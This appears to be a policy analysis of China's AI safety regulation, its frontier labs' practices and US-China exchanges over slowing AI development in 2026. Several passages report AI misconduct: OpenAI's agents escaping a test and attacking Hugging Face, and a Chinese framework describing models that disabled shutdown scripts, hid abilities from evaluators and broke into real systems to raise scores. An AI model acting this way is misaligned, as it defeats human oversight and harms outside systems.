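In 2025 Singer saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replied that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies can do, and that some of what Beijing means by AI safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. Singer makes a good case that the developers' promises are similar. Their conduct is less similar, partly because a Chinese lab can put a lot of work into "safety" that consists of keeping its model from discussing forbidden subjects.

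Chinese and Western labs' practices have converged most on hacking, where the danger is easiest to see. Zhipu's delay, its list of trusted partners and its published test scores resemble what Anthropic did with Mythos four months earlier. By October, Concordia AI had reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that DeepSeek was working to reduce cheating by agents. Of these companies, only Zhipu had signed the Seoul Commitments. The companies probably acted because their models had become more dangerous and they could see how Western labs had handled the same problem.

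The leading American labs still differ from all six Chinese ones in their safety frameworks, test results at launch and release of weights. But these differences don't follow national borders exactly. Mistral publishes no framework and releases many of its weights, so in practice it is closer to DeepSeek than to Anthropic. xAI has a framework but scored below Zhipu and Alibaba overall.

The gap between Chinese and Western labs on the promise to stop has narrowed because Western labs now promise less. Zhipu and MiniMax accepted that promise when they signed the Seoul Commitments, but neither seems to have published the thresholds that would trigger it. Meanwhile, the leading American labs have weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Critics who complain that Chinese labs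 won't match Western restraint are right about openness and testing, but their complaint is weaker on the promise to stop, which would slow labs down the most.

Western labs could also release more of their model weights, as Chinese labs do and as Bessent would like. An American lab that released its strongest model's weights would give up the same control that Zhipu gave up in August.

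## How far Chinese regulation restrains frontier labs

A Chinese lab needs government approval before it opens a chatbot to the public in China, whatever pledges it has signed. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. American labs have no such general duty, although the US government temporarily held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

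### How a lab gets approval

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The filing duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot. The process has roughly four steps:

1. The company assesses its own service. It checks the training data and tests the model's answers against a bank of questions.
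2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office and gives regulators access to the model, so that they can test it themselves.
3. The provincial office and then the national CAC decide whether to accept the filing.
4. The CAC publishes the filing, and apps that use the model must display its name and filing number.

Under Chinese law this is a filing, but Concordia AI thinks it resembles a licensing system, because a company can't launch until both levels of the regulator agree. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office.

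Concordia AI counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. The total reached 1,112 by the end of August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest official count is 1,245 services by October 31, plus 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, or more than two a day. Few of these services can be frontier models, and at that rate the CAC is unlikely to be studying many of them in depth.

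### What the tests cover

The test questions follow a technical document that TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI safety, published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialized services such as medicine. The company also has to check where its training data came from and remove illegal material.

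Under the 2024 document, a company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its question bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse. Those pass marks are reasonable for offensive or politically awkward answers, which each do limited harm, but they would be far too low for instructions on making a virus, because one good answer might be all someone needs to make it.

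Concordia AI notes that the document also mentions long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for hacking, but the 31 risks do not include them. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. The standard is officially a recommendation, but a company can hardly ignore it when the regulator uses it to judge filings.

### Before release

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train a model, let its own staff and agents use it, and have it help build the next one without filing anything. If a Chinese lab had run the internal test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the filing requirement would not have applied. The requirement also doesn't cover services that a Chinese lab offers only abroad.

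California's SB 53 covers more of what happens inside a lab than China's rules do, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. China does have one rule that, since December 2023, has required ethics committees to review some kinds of AI research. Outside experts must also review work on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. But the committee usually belongs to the organization doing the research, and the rule sets no threshold at which a lab must stop training.

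Open-weight models are another gap, because the Measures regulate services and a lab that posts weights on Hugging Face isn't obviously providing one. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* summarizes a paper by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, who found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They see no urgent need to regulate such models yet, but want a permanent assessment center in case capabilities increase suddenly.

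### Which later rules bind

China has added several layers of AI regulation since 2023. The binding rules hardly mention catastrophic risk, which only non-binding documents discuss at length.

| Rule or document | Date | Binding on labs? | What it adds on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes | A general aim of monitoring and assessing AI risks |
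| TC260 standards | Various | Mostly recommended, but some matter for filing | Little so far |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2025 and September 2026 | No | Detailed treatment of misuse, deception and loss of control |
| Export registration | October 2026 | Yes | A record of who sends listed AI technology abroad |

The labelling rules require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files. The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, in a new article that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require labs to run any particular test. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), a negligible sum for a company of Alibaba's size.

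TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks are much closer to Western concerns. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on information content. Version 2.0 also graded risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

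TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities from evaluators, and models that broke out of a test and into real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, though the text names no company. The committee also warns that AI which improves itself might develop faster than people can predict or control. It acknowledges that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

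Yet the same document makes innovation "the first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI. It gives developers guidelines on research and a long appendix on managing agents, but sets no penalties. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since its generative AI measures and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual frameworks.

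Future rules may still resemble the frameworks. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, whose own framework contains red lines. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, safety guardrails, personal data, and services that imitate human companions. None mentions biological weapons or dangerous-capability testing, although work on agents should cover some loss-of-control problems.

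Officials have paid most attention to agents since the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. Between February and March 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings or guidance about it. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing it safely. These measures concern users' security more than a lab's duty to control its own agents, and the guide is not law.

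A general AI law could close many of these gaps. In 2024 the government's legislative plan listed one as under preparation, but officials have since favored smaller steps. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a law that would make developers assess and prevent catastrophes that might follow from a loss of control. Their draft is only a suggestion, and Concordia AI considers it unclear whether China will pass such a law.

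### The October export rules

China's newest binding rule came from trade officials. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The new list was a draft, open for comment until November 15. But the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) also required companies, from October 16, to register before exporting any technology on it. The requirement covers exports already under way and lasts until the final list takes effect.

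China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. They would also ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals exclude access through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model on its owner's servers, so foreigners could still use a controlled model over the internet.

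That exclusion limits the draft's value as a safety measure, because a hacker abroad could use a Chinese model through its API without any export taking place. The draft is also lenient on open releases. The Commerce Ministry's spokesman said they would qualify for automatic licenses, approved more or less as soon as a company applied. Technology already in the public domain would need no license. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

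Much depends on how officials would classify a general model that can also build attacks, as GLM-5.3 can. If they decided such a model contained banned technology, they could presumably stop its release. Two legal scholars have proposed clearer rules, but neither proposal is law. The Jamestown Foundation describes a plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University that would require only a filing for basic models, impose a security assessment and export controls on frontier models, and normally keep the most sensitive models closed. Huang Li wants to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

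### Do Chinese labs face heavier state control?

The Chinese state has more control over its AI labs than people who picture them as unbound rivals assume. Chinese regulators routinely get access to public models before launch, whereas Western labs mostly promised such access voluntarily and were sometimes slow to provide it. Chinese experts quoted in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* point to their country's many layers of AI governance and ask why America, which lacks even a basic federal framework, presents itself as the leader on safety.

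American critics sometimes describe Chinese labs as both controlled by the Communist Party and impossible to restrain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei equipment and treats them as technology developed under the party's authority. The two views conflict, because if the party has that much authority over the labs, it could also restrain them.

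But the control mostly concerns speech, social stability and data. A new model that answers every political question as regulators want, but helps a hacker break into hospitals and deceives its evaluators, could pass the scored tests, provided the hacking help didn't show up in them as illegal content. A model that refuses to help hackers but speaks freely about the Tiananmen massacre would fail. A Western lab's safety framework would normally rank the second model above the first.

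China does regulate its AI labs, but its filing system examines models' political answers and does nothing to slow a lab whose model crosses a dangerous threshold. Western labs' commitments are supposed to apply at that point, so this gap matters more to the argument about Western restraint than the regulation itself. On misalignment and catastrophic misuse, Chinese labs have about as much freedom as the critics say.

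The system may still have some safety value. Every lab that files must already have people who test models, software that filters requests and a contact at the regulator. The CAC could fairly easily add questions about viruses or hacking to the existing tests. Measuring what a model can do as an agent is harder because it takes specialists, secure computers and far more time than checking written answers. CAICT, the state think tank behind the industry pledges, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its voluntary safety benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these categories.

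### Has filing slowed anyone down?

The clearest delays came at the beginning. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public until August 31, when the first group of companies received approval. Part of that wait came before the Measures took effect, and Baidu may have needed some of the time to improve the product anyway.

Since then, filing does not seem to have held back the leading labs much. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after it announced Kimi K3, and Chinese models have been catching up with American ones since DeepSeek-R1. A lab can prepare its paperwork while it is still training a model. Under the standard, the company itself reassesses a model after a major update, which need not take long. Filing probably burdens small companies more, because they have fewer lawyers and testers.

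The export rule hasn't caused an obvious delay either. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, six days after the rule appeared. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule.

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had also removed hacking-related data from the model's training. Moonshot announced this eight days after the draft list was published, but it must have changed the training earlier. The Commerce Ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, so Moonshot may have known about it in advance. It may equally have acted because GLM-5.3 had caused so much alarm in August.

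Enforcement follows the same priorities as testing. Under the Measures, regulators can order a company to fix a problem and suspend its service if it refuses. In June 2025, the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign's targets included apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone a person's voice or face without permission. There is no well-known case of the CAC stopping a frontier model because it was good at hacking or its developer could not control it.

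### How quickly could Beijing impose a slowdown?

The export rule shows how fast the Chinese government can act. The government published a new requirement at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon, and it applied immediately, even to deals in progress. American agencies can also move quickly under existing export law, but a lasting limit on how labs develop models would probably need an act of Congress.

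Chinese regulators took more drastic action in earlier cases outside AI. In November 2020, they halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history. From July 2021 to April 2022, regulators approved no new video games. Although both industries were important to the economy, neither had much chance to resist.

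Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, is certain that Beijing could stop companies from releasing model weights, by law or by other means. Beijing may not need a new law. The Jamestown Foundation reports that by July 2026 the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. They seem to have been at least as worried about losing technology to foreigners as about safety, but they could use the same kind of meeting to order a pause.

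Public launches would be the easiest to stop, because the CAC could refuse new filings. That would not affect training or internal use, which are currently exempt. To slow frontier research, the government would have to limit labs' computing power. Only a few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model, and officials could probably reach all of them within days. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be harder to monitor, although the American rule of November 2026 should reduce their number.

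A pause would also work against Beijing's own aims, because the state wants Chinese models to compete abroad and has encouraged companies and local governments to invest in them. Beijing could exempt military or state laboratories, in which case private labs would slow down while the most secretive projects continued. American officials would also have difficulty verifying an order given in a private meeting, and might not know that a slowdown had begun or that Beijing had ended it a month later.

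## How Beijing and Chinese labs respond to Western restraint

Beijing could probably order its labs to slow down within days. So far, neither Beijing nor any major Chinese lab has offered to slow down in response to Western restraint, although Chinese labs have begun to adopt Western ways of testing models and reporting the results.

### How restraint might spread or backfire

Restraint spreads most easily when other labs copy published safety methods. Common standards may also help, because a Chinese company that sells a model in the EU must meet EU rules and may find it cheaper to follow the same procedure in every market.

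Concern for their reputation could push Chinese labs toward Western safety practices if foreign customers come to expect safety reports like those OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But American caution can also send users to less guarded Chinese models. Hugging Face turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after the July attack because American models refused to help it investigate.

Restraint can also make a lab's warnings more convincing, because it shows the lab will give up time or money to act on them. But if Chinese leaders see the warnings as a plot to hold China back, they will see caution at home as giving in to a rival. Even if they believe the warnings, they might treat an American pause as a chance to catch up.

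### Chinese warnings before September

Some Chinese scientists called for caution well before Amodei's essay. In February 2026, the Communist Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence. In the Chinese text (人民日报, 2026), Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. He thought that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require global cooperation. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". The party's newspaper was willing to print this argument, although Zeng was not announcing policy.

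In April, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. According to Tsinghua University, they warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

The two governments moved more slowly. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that Beijing at first gave AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. It changed its mind when it realized the world expected the two powers to lead and talking had little downside. The governments held one round of talks in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

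AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental AI dialogue, which promised to end a two-year freeze. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic published its *2028* scenarios, which warn about loopholes in chip controls, on May 14, during the leaders' meeting. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that a company asking for cooperation on safety was also trying to cut off China's chips. *People's Daily* welcomed the talks on June 1, but Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) calls the welcome conditional.

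After the attack on Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal, described in detail how OpenAI's agents had escaped. The author wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, and urged leading AI companies to develop models prudently and add the necessary guardrails. He also criticized America's market-led policy for paying too little attention to safety. OpenAI's disclosure gave Chinese writers concrete evidence of the danger, something no American pause had yet done.

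### The response to calls for pacing

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for slower development, China's foreign ministry answered a question about his claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

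In the quoted remarks, Guo objected to the portrayal of China as a threat and called for "open and inclusive" development. Many people took this as a refusal to slow down, including Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, but the remarks don't mention the pace of development and neither support nor rule out a slowdown.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers that same weekend. The first of the six risks he listed was the threat to political and ideological security, for example from fabricated rumors (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly observes that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart, rather than of rogue agents killing everyone.

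Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, although he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public as a precaution, but from Beijing's perspective, an American company had a powerful hacking tool and shared it only with partners it chose. Withholding a model may therefore alarm Chinese officials even if it reassures Americans.

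### Are the Chinese objections fair?

State media went further than the foreign ministry. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) presents the calls as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, says the leading companies want to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers. Another, Liu Dian, argues that audits and safety tests would slow small competitors more than large ones. The article also notes that Amodei published his essay the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge share offering, and that the company was committing more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

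Some of these complaints have merit. Large companies can afford compliance more easily, and David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused the labs of seeking rules that would protect them. Anthropic had not yet slowed its own work. But the article makes the same criticism of OpenAI and omits its two-week pause in August. Anthropic also later delayed pretraining, which weakens the charge that it wanted only other companies to slow down.

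The objection about export controls is much stronger, because Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with demands for chip controls and measures against distillation. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics told *Global Times* that such demands reveal a desire to preserve American advantage. Amodei is unlikely to deny that he wants America to stay ahead, since his plan depends on its lead.

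That explains why America might want the controls, but it gives China no reason to accept a slowdown, as Salib and Goldstein recognized from the American side.

### A channel for AI accidents

Xi visited Washington later in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work toward military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

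The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation. But the channel would only help after something had gone wrong, and it does not commit either country to test its models or slow down.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that support from the two leaders would create "a channel rather than a process" unless the agencies below them could evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The United States also lacked political will, since by early October Trump had turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety. The US government never offered to slow down that autumn, so Beijing had no such offer to accept or refuse.

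### *Qiushi* and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 16, *Qiushi* published a much starker warning. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, it described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

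The article makes it harder to claim that only Americans worry about such scenarios or that the party regards them all as fearmongering. It probably also makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to discuss. However, it does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may see it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the Chinese readout's only line on AI, which said the countries should "strengthen communication and coordination", prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". The day after the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, which seems to extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. None of the three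 statements mentions slower development.

The American rule on overseas data centers, which threatens Moonshot's access to chips, took effect on the day of the meeting. This gave Beijing a new example of the pairing its commentators had complained about in September.

### "Development is paramount"

Amodei and Altman both published essays on November 30 disclosing that they had slowed some of their companies' work. Altman wrote that OpenAI had done so "at a real competitive cost". Senior Chinese experts responded two days later at a forum in Hong Kong, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

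Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder it "simply because of one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Depending on how officials interpreted it, this exception could cover much of what worries Amodei, including models that build their own successors.

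Another speaker, Gong Ke, said that evidence and market forces, rather than a few chief executives, should set the pace of AI development. He proposed treating AI safety like civil aviation, with strict requirements for companies and room for innovation. That comparison allows for more restraint than he may have intended, because aviation regulators keep new aircraft out of service until they pass safety tests and ground them after serious accidents. In 2019, China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 MAX.

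The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that leading AI companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This is a problem for Gao's approach, because if officials can restrict only systems known to be dangerous, and developers recognize the danger too late, targeted rules may come after the accident. Gao and Gong are influential advisers but do not decide national policy, so their remarks are better evidence of expert opinion than of what Beijing would accept in negotiations.

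### What Chinese lab leaders expect

Several Chinese lab leaders have similar ambitions to their American rivals. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but have not yet accepted the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

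Chinese and American researchers may also expect AI to develop differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging gradually through robots and feedback from the physical world, while American researchers are more likely to expect a sudden acceleration in software alone. She suggests that each side's view reflects its strengths, since China has a strong robotics industry and America has far more chips. A warning about software that improves itself within weeks may therefore seem less urgent in China, even to someone who considers AI dangerous.

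But Thorbecke reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to be safe. Zhipu is therefore pursuing a technology that its co-founder thinks no country can make safe alone, which is close to Anthropic's position.

### Following American alignment work

Chorzempa's view that Chinese labs are fast followers who rely on American alignment work fits what some Chinese writers say about their country's AI more generally. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a party journal, that China had long been used to "follow-style innovation" and still depended on others for advanced training chips. This supports Chorzempa only indirectly, because Yang was writing about technology as a whole and wanted China to start leading.

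Free-riding on alignment research does less harm than the term suggests, because Anthropic can still use a method after Zhipu copies it. Publishing an existing method also takes very little time, which is what critics fear Western labs will sacrifice.

Relying on other labs' safety research is also risky. A follower may not employ enough specialists to tell whether a borrowed method works on its own model. It can't copy methods that American labs keep secret, and if it releases its weights, it can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers. A Chinese lab that overtook the Americans would also soon face problems that nobody had solved. These risks support the critics' fear that a leading Chinese lab would be careless, but they also give American labs a reason to keep doing and publishing alignment research.

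### Has Western safety practice spread?

Thorbecke sees recent progress at five Chinese companies. Most of their new measures have an earlier Western counterpart:

| Developer | New safety measure | Earlier Western practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | An 81-page safety report on Hy4, including outside tests for frontier risks | OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar reports, called system cards |
| DeepSeek | An outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | METR examines American labs' models for this risk |
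| Moonshot | Weaker hacking abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anthropic limits hacking help from its public models |
| Zhipu | Security reviews and a staged release for GLM-5.3 | Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected partners |
| Alibaba | New guardrails, with its more powerful model kept closed | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed |

Tencent was the first major Chinese developer to publish such a report with independent tests for frontier risks. Very few Chinese releases up to mid-September came with safety results, so this is a clear improvement, but five examples are too few to show that the practice is routine.

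The resemblance and CAICT's use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples for Chinese companies both suggest Western influence. But the Chinese labs also had reasons of their own. Their models had become much better at hacking, and officials had recently announced plans to legislate for the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke adds that the party has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its control. Alibaba may have kept its model closed simply to make more money from it.

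The most likely explanation is that danger and pressure at home led Chinese labs to act, and that Western labs had already worked out many of the methods. If so, Western openness would matter even if it persuaded no one in Beijing to be careful, because a lab that decides to test for loss of control can start with existing tests.

### Has anyone in China slowed down in response?

There is no comparable evidence that Chinese labs slow down when Western labs do. Zhipu's two-week wait before releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the clearest Chinese delay on safety grounds, but it came before Amodei called for pacing and did not delay training. No leading Chinese lab has announced a pause in training for safety reasons.

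But Western labs have given them little restraint to follow. OpenAI's pauses were short, and other American labs carried on. Amodei did not disclose Anthropic's pretraining delay until November 30, so a Chinese lab could hardly have matched it by early December.

Chinese labs also showed no clear sign of speeding up to exploit these pauses. They were already trying to catch up, and a few weeks' delay at one American company gave them little extra opportunity. The autumn's events are therefore weak evidence about whether China would follow an American example of restraint or take advantage of it.

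Chinese officials and party journals increasingly describe loss of control over AI as a real danger, so disbelief in the risk is probably not the main obstacle to an agreement. Beijing's dislike of export controls and of the demand that America stay ahead is at least as important. A joint American slowdown lasting several months, with some relief from chip controls in return for verified Chinese limits, would test Beijing's willingness to reach an agreement far better than anything American labs or the White House have tried so far.
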